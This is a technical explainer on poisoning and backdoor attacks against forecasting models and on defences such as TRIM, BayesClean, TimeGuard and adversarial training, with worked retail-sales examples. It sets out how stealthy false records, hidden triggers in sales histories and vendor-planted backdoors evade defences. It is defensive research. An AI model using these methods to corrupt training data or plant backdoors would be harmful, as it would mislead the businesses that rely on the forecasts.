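Huber loss, an older tool from robust statistics, keeps every record and limits its influence. For an error r and a threshold k, the loss is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 otherwise

Under squared loss, a record's influence on the model is proportional to its error. Huber loss caps that influence once the error reaches a threshold, k. With k = 6, two false sales of 200 move the estimate from 100 to 101.5, compared with 120 under squared loss. Two false sales of 106 move it to 101.2 under either loss, because every error is below k.

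Huber loss limited the damage from poisoning in one experiment but increased it in another. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, added 2% false records to the warfarin data. The median error of seven models rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the share of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about a fifth. The Huber model's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. On the house prices, Jagielski and colleagues found that Huber regression made the mean squared error 3.28 times as large as with no defence.

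Differences between the two attacks probably explain this. Müller and colleagues' attacker takes records similar to the real ones, finds those whose outcome is nearest one end of the permitted range, and moves that outcome to the other end. In sales data, that would turn a bestseller's weekly figure into zero. Huber loss handles the resulting huge errors well. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker optimises the inputs as well as the outcomes, and produces records that resemble genuine ones. Huber loss caps the error, but the pull on a weight is the capped error multiplied by the input, so an unusual input can still give a false record a lot of influence. The house-price data had 275 inputs, and *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) likewise reports that robust regression could not withstand targeted attacks on data with many dimensions.

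SEVER, one of the defences that Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, compares the records' gradients. A record's gradient shows how the parameters would have to change to fit that record better. SEVER uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and gives high outlier scores to the records that lie far along it. This could expose a group of false records that all push one weight the same way. When the model estimates only a mean, there is only one direction, so SEVER ranks the ten sales figures by the size of their errors, as TRIM does.

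*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) offers a related spectral test that can flag unusual patterns in the raw data before anyone trains a model. Its theory covers linear regression and false records that share a signal, as they do in many backdoor attacks. A few records that understate promotions may not share such a conspicuous signal, so the test could miss them.

### False records that pass for noise

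TRIM's inventors assume that false records close to the genuine ones contribute little to the poisoning, so they accept that some will survive trimming. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), which introduced a defence called Proda, makes the same assumption. Proda fits models to many small random groups of records, finds the records that each model fits best, refits each model to those records, and keeps the model with the lowest error.

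The assumption is reasonable when an attacker falsifies one record, but it becomes doubtful when they can falsify a thousand. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that many companies buy their sensors from the same few makers, so an attacker who can break into one device can often break into many with little extra effort. Such an attacker can make many small changes instead of a few large ones, as can an insider or someone who hacks a supply-chain data feed.

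Their attack weighs damage against the risk of detection. It chooses false records that maximise

α × damage − (1 − α) × detection risk

Damage is the poisoned model's mean squared error on clean data. To measure the risk, the method takes the model that clean data would have produced and shifts it up and then down by σ, the typical size of its errors. It calculates the false records' squared error against each shifted model and multiplies the two results. The risk is therefore low when the false records lie about σ above or below the clean prediction, as many genuine records do. For the eight sales figures, σ is about 2.4, so the stealthiest false value would be near 102.4. The method rescales damage and risk so that neither dominates, then improves the false records in batches by calculating how a small change to each would alter the trained model.

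The attacker cares only about damage at α = 1 and almost only about stealth at α = 0.1. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence is in use. The tests covered four data sets, with up to 45% of the records false.

| Data | Training records | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

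None of these is sales data. The researchers also split the records at random rather than by date, to keep natural change over time from affecting the results. Retailers can't avoid such change, so they have to tell poisoning apart from a shift in customers' tastes.

Making the attack stealthier weakened it against an undefended model but made it much harder to defend against. When the attack was designed mainly for stealth, most of the defences made the linear model less accurate than it was with no defence. Even against the attack that ignored stealth, some defences helped only when fewer than about 15% of the records were false, and did harm above that level. Huber regression did poorly on every data set except the appliances data. Small neural networks had larger errors than the linear models, and the defences helped them less on the loan data.

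Some of the harm these defences did at low poisoning rates may come from how the researchers set them up. They planned for up to 45% poisoning, so they set the defences that need a fixed rejection rate to reject 40% of the records, however many were false. When only 5% of the records are false, such a defence discards more than a third of the genuine data even if it catches every false record.

The same paper tests TRIM under fairer conditions, using synthetic data in which the true relationship is a straight line with random noise and TRIM is given the exact number of false points. It still begins to miss false points when they make up about 24% of the data. The researchers believe this happens because the false points pull the fitted line towards themselves, which leaves genuine points with errors at least as large as those of the false ones, so TRIM removes the wrong points. The same thing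 happened in the sales example, where two false values in ten were enough to make 96 look like the worst record.

Whether an attacker could reach 24% depends on which records the company counts. One supplier's entries may be a tiny part of everything a supermarket records. But each supplier writes all the promised delivery dates for its own goods, so if the retailer fits a separate delivery model for each supplier, a dishonest supplier controls every promised date in its model's training data.

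### A cut-off based on uncertainty

BayesClean, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own defence, does not require a guess at the number of false records. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted value μ and also a predictive variance, a measure of how far the actual value might reasonably fall from μ:

predictive variance = noise in the data + uncertainty about the weights

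BayesClean estimates the noise from all the training data, including any false records. If those records are inconsistent with the rest, the estimated noise grows and the accepted range widens. The number of records it rejects therefore depends on the data, whereas TRIM drops a fixed number.

The method keeps records within 0.5 predictive standard deviations of the prediction, rejects those beyond 1.5, and flags the ones in between for inspection. In the experiments, the researchers rejected the flagged records too. That is a severe rule. If errors follow a normal distribution, only about 38% of genuine records fall within half a standard deviation of the prediction. (The formula printed in the paper would never reject a positive value for being too low. The text describes an interval around the prediction, and the arithmetic here follows the text.)

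The rule accepts values from roughly 99.5 to 102.9 when applied to the sales figures with two false values of 106. It keeps 100, 100, 101 and 102, whose mean of 100.75 is a better estimate than both TRIM's 101.25 and the undefended 101.2. However, it also discards four genuine records.

On the four data sets, BayesClean outperformed most of its rivals once more than about 20% to 30% of the records were false, including when the attacker was trying to avoid detection. At low poisoning rates it was only competitive with them. It also helped protect neural networks, even though its own model is linear, but there too some defended networks did worse than undefended ones. The rivals always rejected 40% of the records, which complicates the comparison, especially where far fewer were false.

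The paper reports no test against an attacker who knew about BayesClean. Such an attacker could place every false record just inside the cut-off. As a rough calculation for a simple average, suppose one record in five is false and lies 0.4 standard deviations above the true average. With no defence, these records would shift the average by 0.08 standard deviations. BayesClean would keep all of them but only about a third of the genuine records, so false records would make up around 40% of what remained. The shift would more than double to about 0.2 standard deviations, which is still modest.

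### Guessing the poisoned share

TRIM requires the number of false records as an input, and a company doesn't know that number. Müller and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong guess by adding 4% false records to three data sets and running TRIM with assumed rates from zero to 10%. The error rose when the assumed rate was above or below 4%. Too low a guess leaves false records in the data, while too high a guess removes genuine ones, so that the remaining data no longer represent the cases the model will be used on.

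iTrim, an improved version of TRIM, estimates the share of poisoned records. It runs TRIM with a series of rising guesses and measures the model's error on the records that remain. This error drops sharply while TRIM is still removing false records, then levels off. iTrim picks the first guess at which the drop becomes negligible. On the poisoned warfarin data, it reduced the median error from 11.07 to 8.51, close to the 8.49 achieved with clean data. Across 26 data sets, it consistently beat TRIM with the assumed share fixed at 14%.

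The sharp drop occurs only when false records have extreme errors, as they do in this attack. False values near the true ones would produce no clear drop, so iTrim would probably stop at one of its lowest guesses and remove little. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not include iTrim in their comparison. Computing time is another limit. The iTrim experiments allowed up to 20 fits of the model for each of six guesses, which took a couple of minutes on data sets of at most 10,000 records. Up to 120 training runs of a large neural forecaster would take much longer.

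For a forecaster, the meaning of "poisoned share" is unclear because one false day can appear in many training examples. In the oat-milk model described earlier, it can appear in 84, and two years of daily sales give that model only 647 examples. Four false days, spaced far enough apart, affect 336 examples. That is more than half, so TRIM's guarantee no longer applies, even though fewer than 1% of the sales figures are false. A company that wants to trim should therefore look for false figures in the stored sales history rather than treat each window as a separate record.

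A defence called DUTI avoids the guessing by using a small set of trusted records, which are known to be correct. It looks for the training records with the greatest influence on the model's error on that set. In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' tests, it had 101 trusted records for the loans, 48 for heart disease, eight for the Boston houses and 296 for the appliances, or about 3% of each training set. DUTI generally performed well but did poorly on the Boston houses, perhaps because eight houses are too few to represent a city. The researchers drew the trusted records from the same clean data on which the attack tried to cause errors, which may have made the damage easier for DUTI to find.

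A retailer could build a trusted set from audited stock counts and paid invoices. For 10,000 products over a year, 3% of the daily figures comes to about 110,000 records, so the retailer would have to use a smaller share or choose the records carefully. It should favour records that bear on the forecasts an attacker would want to change. In the earlier example, two audited promotions would reveal the problem with the December forecast, but records from ordinary weeks would not. Whoever maintains the set should not be able to edit the sales database, or an insider could corrupt both.

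### Promotions and shortages that really happened

Suppose nobody is attacking the retailer in the December example, and its model has no separate weight for promotions. If someone sets TRIM to remove two records as a precaution, it removes the two promotions, whose errors of about 60 are by far the largest. The model then forecasts an ordinary week for next December, and the retailer runs out of stock.

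A separate weight for promotions prevents this as long as the promotion records are accurate. If the attacker adds three false promotions at 100 cartons to the two genuine ones, the five records average 124. The genuine records then have errors of 36 and the false ones errors of 24, so TRIM, set to remove three records, the correct number, removes both genuine promotions and one false one. The forecast falls to 100, compared with 124 if the retailer had done nothing.

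Records from shortages need more care because they can distort one model but be essential to another. Dropping a shop's zero sales from when its shelf was empty improves the demand forecast. But if a port strike stretched a delivery from six days to 20, that record is accurate, and a travel-time model trained without it will still predict six days when the next strike begins.

Trimming also makes demand look steadier than it is. If demand is normally distributed and a company removes the 40% of records furthest from the mean, the standard deviation of the remaining records is less than half the true value. In the ordering example from the first section, halving the apparent variability raised the expected cost from 280 to about 308, even though the forecast mean was correct. With BayesClean's half-standard-deviation rule, the expected cost would be about 339. A company can avoid this loss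 by fitting the forecast to the trimmed records but estimating the spread of demand from all the records it has no specific reason to distrust.

No experiment described here measured how many records of genuine promotions or shortages these defences delete. In the work closest to product demand forecasting, *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks*, VandenHeuvel, Wu and Wang (2023) warn that standard load-forecasting methods are not robust to falsified demand data. Regional electricity use is much smoother than sales of a single product, so an outlier in electricity data is a better sign of tampering than a sudden jump in oat milk sales.

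For sales data, a large error is a better reason to check a record than to delete it. A real promotion also shows up in invoices, price changes and deliveries, and an attacker who can write to the sales table may not be able to forge them all. But a company can check only a limited number of records. Under BayesClean's published settings, the band meant for inspection would contain almost half of all genuine records if errors are normally distributed, so a retailer would have to reserve manual checks for records that could change a large order.

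## Hidden triggers in forecasting models and how training can resist them

Ordinary accuracy checks miss a backdoor when the test data doesn't contain its trigger. Trimming the training records that a model fits poorly can also miss the ones that planted the backdoor, because a forecaster can learn to fit the trigger and the false outcome paired with it very well.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a false future

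*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced what it describes as the first backdoor attack on models that forecast many series together. The attacker picks certain moments and channels in the training history, then overwrites those channels' readings just before each moment with a trigger and just after it with a false future. A forecaster trained on this history learns that the false future follows the trigger.

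Suppose a shop sells about 100 cartons of oat milk a day. An insider changes four days of stored sales to 103, 98, 104 and 95, and the next seven to 90, 80, 70, 60, 70, 80 and 90. He does the same at other points in the history, so the model learns to forecast a slump after that four-day pattern. Months later he enters the pattern in the live sales record, the forecast drops, and the shop orders too little. The oat milk forecast is accurate on all other days, and so are the forecasts for light bulbs, whose history he didn't change.

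BackTime varies its triggers, using a neural network to fit each one to the recent readings within a size limit. The network is trained using a surrogate model. The attack targets moments that a clean model forecasts badly, because Lin and colleagues found that forecasting models learn the false future values most readily then. In sales data, those moments would probably include promotions and shortages, when people expect unusual figures.

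Lin and colleagues tested the attack on three data sets of road-traffic readings, one of weather readings and one of electricity-transformer readings. The models took 12 time steps as input and predicted the next 12. The researchers inserted the trigger and measured the mean absolute error between the forecast and the attacker's false future. A lower value of this target error means a more successful attack. On the traffic data set PEMS03, the target error averaged 35.6 for clean models without a trigger and 17.5 for poisoned models with one. Poisoning raised the error on clean inputs only from 17.3 to 18.2.

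A trigger made of random numbers brought the average target error down to 22.0, so a crude attack can do much of the damage. But the random trigger had no effect on a forecaster called TimesNet, where BackTime cut the target error from 28.6 to 20.8, even though its triggers were developed on a different forecaster.

The default settings poison 3% of moments in 30% of channels. Each poisoned moment involves 11 false readings, four for the trigger and seven for the false future, so up to a third of a poisoned channel's history is false. For a shop with 100 products and two years of daily sales, that means 22 moments in each of 30 products, or 7,260 false figures. The attack still worked with half as many moments. Fake orders cannot create the slumps, so the attacker would need write access to the stored sales, and many of the false figures would not match stock counts.

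### From 12 steps ahead to 720

Twelve steps cover one hour of five-minute traffic readings, or 12 days of daily sales. BackTime is much weaker over longer periods. When *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 96-step forecasts of hourly transformer readings, the target error was only 4% lower than for a clean model. The paper's own attack, also called BadTime, lowered the target error by 57% at 96 steps and by 47% at 720 steps, or 30 days. The false future filled just over half of each forecast. A shop's 28-day forecast of daily sales has 28 steps, which is between the lengths in the two studies' main tests.

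BadTime places its trigger in the channels that most influence the target channel, using the time lag at which each one best predicts the target. A trigger for oat milk might therefore sit partly in last week's coffee sales, where someone investigating a strange oat milk forecast would be less likely to look.

The attacker in BadTime also has far more access, because he runs the outside company that the victim sends its data and model design to for training. He can change the training procedure as well as the data, and make the model give the backdoor extra weight. When Xiang and colleagues restored the standard training objective, the target error at 96 steps rose from 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.75 for BackTime. This removed more than half of BadTime's advantage, so much of its longer reach comes from control over training.

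A retailer that hires a vendor to train its forecaster risks getting back a model with a backdoor. Stock counts would not reveal it, because the retailer's own records are still correct. The retailer can use those records to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on trusted data. Xiang and colleagues measured how much of the backdoor this removes, where 100% means that the target error returns to that of a clean model. Across three data sets, fine-tuning on 5% of the training data removed 18% to 52%, and fine-tuning on half of it removed 86% to 95%. Pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that are least active on clean data, removed at most 34%.

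The model's error on clean data stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model throughout, so the retailer could not use accuracy to tell whether the backdoor was gone. A company that can fine-tune on half of its data should consider training its own model.

### Thirteen defences borrowed from classifiers

Companies that train their own forecasters still have to worry about poisoned data. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 defences designed for classifiers and tested them on forecasters. Three filter the data before training, three change the training itself, four repair the trained model and three look for triggers at run time.

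The run-time detectors did little better than guessing. The best averaged an AUROC of about 0.55. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered window as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

For the other ten, the researchers measured clean error and target error, which a defender wants to be high. A high target error can mislead, however. A defence that ruins the model also raises it, because a bad forecast misses the attacker's false future just as it misses the real one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore combine the two errors in a score called the Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating (FDER). With P for target error, C for clean error, and P₀ and C₀ for the same errors without a defence,

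FDER = ½ × [1 + max(0, 1 − P₀/P) − max(0, 1 − C₀/C)]

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that doubles both errors. A score near 1 means the target error rose many times over with little loss of accuracy. The table shows results for some of the defences on PEMS03 under the BackTime attack, averaged over three forecasters. It includes TimeGuard, the researchers' own method.

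| Defence | What it does | Needs trusted data | Clean error | Target error | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.6 | 14.2 | – |
| Spectral | Removes outlying windows before training | No | 18.7 | 15.2 | 0.539 |
| ABL | Unlearns windows that the model learns suspiciously fast | No | 18.8 | 14.5 | 0.509 |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on trusted windows | Yes | 18.9 | 18.2 | 0.594 |
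| Fine-pruning | Prunes the network, then fine-tunes it | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 | 0.623 |
| PDB | Plants a backdoor of the defender's own, whose effect the defender can reverse | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.639 |
| TimeGuard | Learns only from windows it trusts, chosen separately for each channel | No | 18.0 | 39.3 | 0.808 |

PDB was the best of the borrowed defences, but its forecasting version was helped by the assumption that the defender knows how long the attacker's trigger is, which Nguyen and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

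FDER is flawed too, because it rewards distance from the attacker's target even when the forecast is wrong. Suppose real demand is 100 cartons, the attacker wants a forecast of 40, and the undefended model gives 45. If clean error is unchanged, a defended model that correctly forecasts 100 is 60 away from the target and scores 0.96. One that forecasts 160 is 120 away and scores 0.98, although the shop would order far too much. A retailer should also compare triggered forecasts with real sales.

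### Why most of them failed

Filters such as Spectral judge a whole window at once, but an attacker may poison only a few of its channels. If a filter averaged suspicion scores over 100 products, with clean products scoring 1 and three poisoned ones scoring 3, the average would rise from 1 to 1.06. Ordinary differences between weeks could easily be larger than that. In the experiments, the filters failed even with 30% of the channels poisoned. An attack on one product out of thousands would be even harder to detect this way. Discarding the whole window would also waste good data on the other products.

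ABL instead relies on how early an example's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) drops. A classifier often learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones because the trigger is an easy cue, so their loss drops sooner. In forecasting models, this difference doesn't last long. When Nguyen and colleagues trained one on poisoned weather data, the losses of poisoned and clean windows became similar within the first few epochs, or passes through the training data.

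Overlapping windows probably make this worse. With 12 steps of input and 12 of output, the 11 false readings around one chosen moment appear in 34 windows. Only one of these has the whole trigger in its input and the whole false future in its output. The rest contain fragments, some of which are hard to learn, and a defence that looks for windows that are easy to learn will miss those.

### How TimeGuard chooses what to learn from

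TimeGuard keeps a separate pool of trusted windows for each channel. If oat milk looks suspicious in a certain window but light bulbs do not, the model learns to predict the light bulb sales in that window and ignores its error on oat milk. The training loss is the average error over all trusted pairs of window and product:

loss = Σ m(t,c) × error(t,c) / Σ m(t,c)

Here m(t,c) is 1 if window t is in the trusted pool for product c, and 0 otherwise. No trusted data are needed to start the pools. TimeGuard fills them as follows:

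1. **Backward prediction.** It trains a second model for ten epochs to work out the past of each window from its future. The attacker has arranged for the trigger to predict the false future, but not for the false future to predict what came before it. Poisoned windows should therefore be hard to predict backwards. For each product, the 20% of windows with the smallest backward error pass.
2. **Neighbour distance.** Windows that contain the same trick look alike. TimeGuard calculates the correlation r between each window and the others for the same product, takes 1 − r as the distance, and averages the distances to the 20 or 32 nearest neighbours. The 20% of windows with the largest average distance pass. The calculation gives most weight to readings near the boundary between past and future, where the trigger meets the false future. Four steps away the weight is down to 14%, and six steps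 away to about 1%.
3. **A cautious start.** The forecaster trains for ten epochs on the windows that passed both tests. If the tests were independent, that would be about 4% of all windows, or 26 of the 647 examples that two years of sales give the oat-milk model.
4. **Gradual enlargement.** Over the next 90 epochs, the pool grows from 20% to 50% of the windows. In each epoch, TimeGuard measures the neighbour distances again, this time against windows outside the pool, where poisoned ones should be more common. It shortlists the most distant windows and admits those with the lowest forecasting loss. With 1,000 windows and a pool of 200, it might shortlist 300. At the end it would shortlist 750 and admit 500.

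Nguyen and colleagues support the neighbour test with a theorem about a simplified forecaster that predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar past windows. The theorem limits how far a triggered forecast can be from the attacker's target, and this limit shrinks as the poisoned windows become more alike. It shows that similarity helps the attacker, but not that an attack with more varied windows must fail.

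The paper also reports how TimeGuard performed with parts removed or changed. When it judged whole windows instead of single channels, its FDER under BackTime on PEMS03 fell from 0.808 to 0.507, about the same as with no defence. When it enlarged the pools by loss alone, the score fell to 0.586. Dropping both opening tests barely changed the score, which was 0.799. The paper calls those tests critical, but in these results most of the protection seems to come from the separate pools and the way they grow.

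### Where TimeGuard worked and where it didn't

On the PEMS03 traffic data, TimeGuard raised the target error under the BackTime attack from 14.2 to 39.3, while clean error rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. On the weather data, the target error rose from 15.9 to 66.5 with no loss of accuracy. Training took 1.58 times as long as usual, and the finished model runs at normal speed.

The results were much weaker on ETTm1, the transformer readings. Under BackTime, TimeGuard's FDER was 0.652, compared with 0.648 for PDB, and clean error rose by about 14%, from 1.11 to 1.27. The paper's headline claim that clean error stays within 5% holds for PEMS03 but not for ETTm1.

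Simple fine-tuning sometimes did better than TimeGuard. With the FEDformer forecaster, fine-tuning scored 0.687 on ETTm1 under BackTime, compared with 0.582 for TimeGuard, and 0.942 against 0.883 on the weather data. But fine-tuning had the advantage of using 5% of the training windows that were known to be clean. A retailer with audited sales records should therefore try both methods, while TimeGuard makes most sense for a retailer without such records.

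TimeGuard also remained effective when the attacker knew how it worked. Nguyen and colleagues modified BackTime so that its poisoned windows were easier to predict backwards and less like one another. The modified attack was slightly weaker than the original against undefended models, with a target error of 15.3 instead of 14.2, but stronger against TimeGuard, with a target error of 30.6 instead of 39.3. TimeGuard's FDER fell from 0.808 to 0.744, still well above that of any of the borrowed defences under the original attack. This is encouraging, but the figures come from one attack, designed by the people who built the defence, on a single traffic data set.

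An attacker might instead make the trigger and the false future resemble common patterns in the real data. The paper acknowledges that poisoned and clean windows can then be hard to tell apart. One of its tests used triggers copied from stretches of real data that came before something similar to the false future. TimeGuard scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on the three data sets, although on PEMS03 this attack was weaker than BackTime to begin with.

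Sales differ from all three of these data sets. Nguyen and colleagues report that TimeGuard also works on count data, the type closest to unit sales, but slow-selling products could still cause problems. If a product sells nothing for the whole window, its sales do not vary, so the correlation in the neighbour test is undefined. The retailer would need a separate rule for such windows.

TimeGuard may also exclude real promotions from its trusted pools. A two-for-one offer every Friday produces very similar windows, so the neighbour test may treat them as poisoned. A yearly promotion is unusual enough to pass that test, but the model will probably forecast it badly at first, and TimeGuard admits the windows with the lowest loss. In both cases the model could learn little about real promotions, and the average clean error might hardly change. Before using TimeGuard, a retailer should check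 how many known promotions reach the trusted pools and add by hand any missing ones that invoices confirm.

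## Adversarial training of forecasting models

Adversarial training prepares a forecasting model for records that someone falsifies after training, which screening the training data cannot protect against. The model trains on windows of past data altered to make its forecasts as wrong as possible, while the outcomes it has to predict stay the same.

In symbols, the training looks for the parameters θ that

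minimise the average over (x, y) in D of [ max over δ in S of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here y is the true outcome for window x, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as all changes of at most 10 units per reading. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who chooses a perturbation after seeing the model. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attacker has perturbed.

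### One training step

Nobody can try every perturbation in S, so most researchers search with projected gradient descent (PGD). A training step then goes as follows:

1. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each reading.
2. Move every reading by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any reading that has moved beyond the limit.
4. Repeat these three operations for a set number of rounds.
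5. Update the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the altered window.

Suppose a model forecasts a shop's daily sales as 1.5 times yesterday's sales, minus 0.8 times the previous day's, plus 0.3 times those of the day before that. After three days of 100 cartons, it forecasts 100. The shop then sells 104, so the forecast is 4 too low, and the attacker wants to push it lower. With α = 5, the first round lowers the two readings with positive weights to 95 and raises the other to 105, which gives a forecast of 87. The second round changes the readings to 90, 110 and 90, which lowers the forecast to 74 and increases the error to 30. If each reading can move at most 10 from its original value, a third round changes nothing.

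Suppose a second window also holds three daily readings of 100, but the shop then sells 96. The attack now raises the forecast to 126, and the error is again 30. For squared error, the gradient for each weight is 2 × (forecast − outcome) × reading. The gradients averaged over the two altered windows are 600, −600 and 600. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the weights change from 1.5, −0.8 and 0.3 to 1.494, −0.794 and 0.294.

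All three weights have moved towards zero, so the attacker can shift the forecast slightly less. Ordinary training on the same two windows would have left the weights unchanged, because the errors of −4 and 4 cancel out. As a side effect, the model now forecasts 99.4 after three days with sales of 100. A second step on the same two windows lowers this to 99.2. If training continued on these windows alone, the forecast would settle at about 98.6, slightly below the average sales of 100.

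Projected gradient descent (PGD) can miss the worst perturbation. For piecewise linear neural networks, *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) finds it with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises over yes-or-no choices as well as quantities. In that study of electricity demand, adversarial training cut the error on attacked samples by more than half and added 1% to the percentage error on clean samples.

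### What the training costs to run

Each round of PGD needs about as much computation as one ordinary training step, so training takes roughly six times as long with five rounds and about 101 times as long with 100. A retailer that retrains every week would need this extra time every week, though Zanotti's results suggest that it could retrain less often with little loss of accuracy.

*Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) avoids most of the extra computation by generating the altered inputs once, before training starts. It uses fixed patterns, such as scaling the readings or ramping them up, and reports that the model stays robust. However, the altered inputs stay the same while the model changes during training, so they can become less effective against it. The changes of −10, +10 and −10 that caused such a large error in the forecaster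 with weights 1.5, −0.8 and 0.3 would shift the forecast by only 4 if the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An attacker who recalculated the changes for these weights could shift it by 10.

Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can distort the forecast for one series by making small changes to others. They also developed an algorithm that learns to generate such changes while training the forecaster to withstand them. They report that it worked better than the defences they compared it with.

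### Why some movement is unavoidable

For a linear forecaster, no search is necessary. If each reading can move by at most 10, the attacker raises every reading with a positive weight by 10 and lowers every reading with a negative weight by 10. The forecast then moves by

10 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

Suppose an attacker can change each of the last three sales figures by up to 10 units. If a linear forecaster gives those figures weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker can shift its forecast by at most 10 units. With weights of 1.5, −0.8 and 0.3, the maximum shift is 26 units. Both forecasters predict 100 from a flat series of 100, so a test on steady, clean sales would not distinguish them.

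Training cannot push the figure below 10 as long as the weights add up to one, because the sum of their absolute values is then at least one. If sales really rise from 100 to 110 and stay there, the forecast should rise by 10. An attacker who adds 10 to every reading of 100 produces the same window, so the model has to give the same forecast.

A forecasting model can get below this limit only by responding less to its input data. For example, a model that predicts 50 plus half the recent average also forecasts 100 from a flat series of 100, and the attacker can shift that forecast by only 5. But if sales permanently double, it will forecast 150 cartons a day when the shop needs 200.

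An attacker can more easily shift the forecasts of a model that follows trends. The table compares three forecasters on sales that have risen from 80 to 90 to 100. If the trend continues, the next figure will be 110.

| Weights, latest day first | Furthest an attacker can move the forecast | Forecast after 80, 90, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 10 | 93 |
| 1.5, −0.8, 0.3 | 26 | 102 |
| 1.5, 0, −0.5 | 20 | 110 |

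For a linear forecaster that extends every steady trend correctly from three readings, the lowest possible figure is 20, because it has to give the latest reading extra weight and an older one negative weight. A longer window lowers this minimum, since a small negative weight on a distant reading is enough. With 56 days the minimum is about 10.4, but the forecaster then assumes that the trend has lasted that long.

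The forecaster in the middle row is both easier to attack and less accurate on this trend than the one below it. Adversarial training could make such a model both more robust and more accurate. Once a model can no longer improve on both, making it more robust lowers its accuracy.

Forecasts that run many days ahead can magnify a false reading. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) studied a forecaster that carries an internal summary of the series forward and feeds its own predictions back in. They prove that when the linear version of this loop is unstable, their bound on the damage grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. If each daily step multiplied an error by 1.05, a false shift of 10 cartons would grow to 39 after 28 days. At 0.95, it would shrink to 2.4. Engineers can check whether a linear model is stable before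 starting adversarial training.

### RDAT and the choice of sensors

Anyone who adversarially trains a traffic forecaster must choose which of a road network's hundreds of sensors to alter readings from. In *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) found that altering a random 80% of the sensors at each training step made training unstable, while altering 10% made it steadier and produced a more robust model. Always altering the best-connected sensors also worked less well than choosing new ones at random.

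Their method, RDAT, trains a second neural network to choose the sensors. This network receives a reward when its choice raises the forecaster's error by more than an existing selection rule does. The error alone would be a poor reward, because it falls as the forecaster becomes more robust, however good the choices are. RDAT also tries to stop the forecaster from forgetting sensors from earlier in training. It uses the previous round's forecaster as a teacher and penalises the new one when its forecast from altered data differs from the teacher's forecast from clean data.

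Liu and colleagues altered 10% of the sensors in training and 20% in testing. Each search took five rounds, and a reading could move by up to half the range of the data, which is a large change. The table gives the mean absolute error under the strongest of their five attacks. PEMS-BAY records speeds in miles per hour, and PEMS-D4 records vehicles per five minutes. TRADE is an older method meant to balance clean accuracy against robustness.

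| Training | PEMS-BAY, clean | PEMS-BAY, attacked | PEMS-D4, clean | PEMS-D4, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 | 7.82 | 22.4 | 106.2 |
| Adversarial, random sensors | 1.89 | 2.20 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| TRADE | 1.82 | 2.94 | 22.2 | 37.2 |
| RDAT | 1.80 | 2.09 | 24.4 | 27.5 |

Plain adversarial training with random sensors provides nearly all the protection. RDAT improves on it for PEMS-BAY, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On PEMS-D4, RDAT's advantage under attack is smaller than the typical variation between the five training runs, and its clean error is 9% higher than the undefended model's. A retailer trying adversarial training could therefore start with the simple version and alter the data for a small random share of its products at each training step.

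The attackers in these tests had full knowledge of the model, which makes the tests demanding. But their attacks used the same kind of search as the training, with the same limit per reading, and differed only in how many sensors they altered and how they chose them.

### Two wind-power forecasters with opposite results

The benefit of adversarial training depends heavily on the forecasting model. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) tests it on two models. One predicts the output of all the wind turbines in Germany from weather maps. The other predicts the output of a single wind farm from its last 12 hourly readings and the wind speeds forecast for the next eight hours.

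The attacker could change any wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. The researchers chose this limit because a change of that size should never shift the output of a common turbine by more than 10% of its maximum. They ran PGD for 100 rounds on every training sample and trained the models only on the altered samples. The table shows the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight, as a percentage of installed capacity.

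| Forecaster | Training | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, from weather maps | Ordinary | 5.24 | 46.18 |
| Germany, from weather maps | Adversarial | 6.22 | 7.77 |
| Single wind farm | Ordinary | 12.90 | 15.30 |
| Single wind farm | Adversarial | 13.24 | 14.99 |

Attacks made the weather-map model useless before adversarial training, but afterwards it performed nearly as well under attack as on clean data. The wind-farm model was already robust to attack, and adversarial training made little difference.

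Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The weather-map model takes in 42,500 wind speeds for each hour it predicts. If each had a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, the absolute weights would add up to 42.5, compared with 2.6 for the more vulnerable of the two sales forecasters above. With real weather data, most of the inputs' effects on the forecast would cancel out, but an attacker can alter the inputs so that their effects add up. A retail model that takes in 56 days of sales for 100 products has 5,600 inputs, so it may be closer to the weather-map model than to the wind-farm one.

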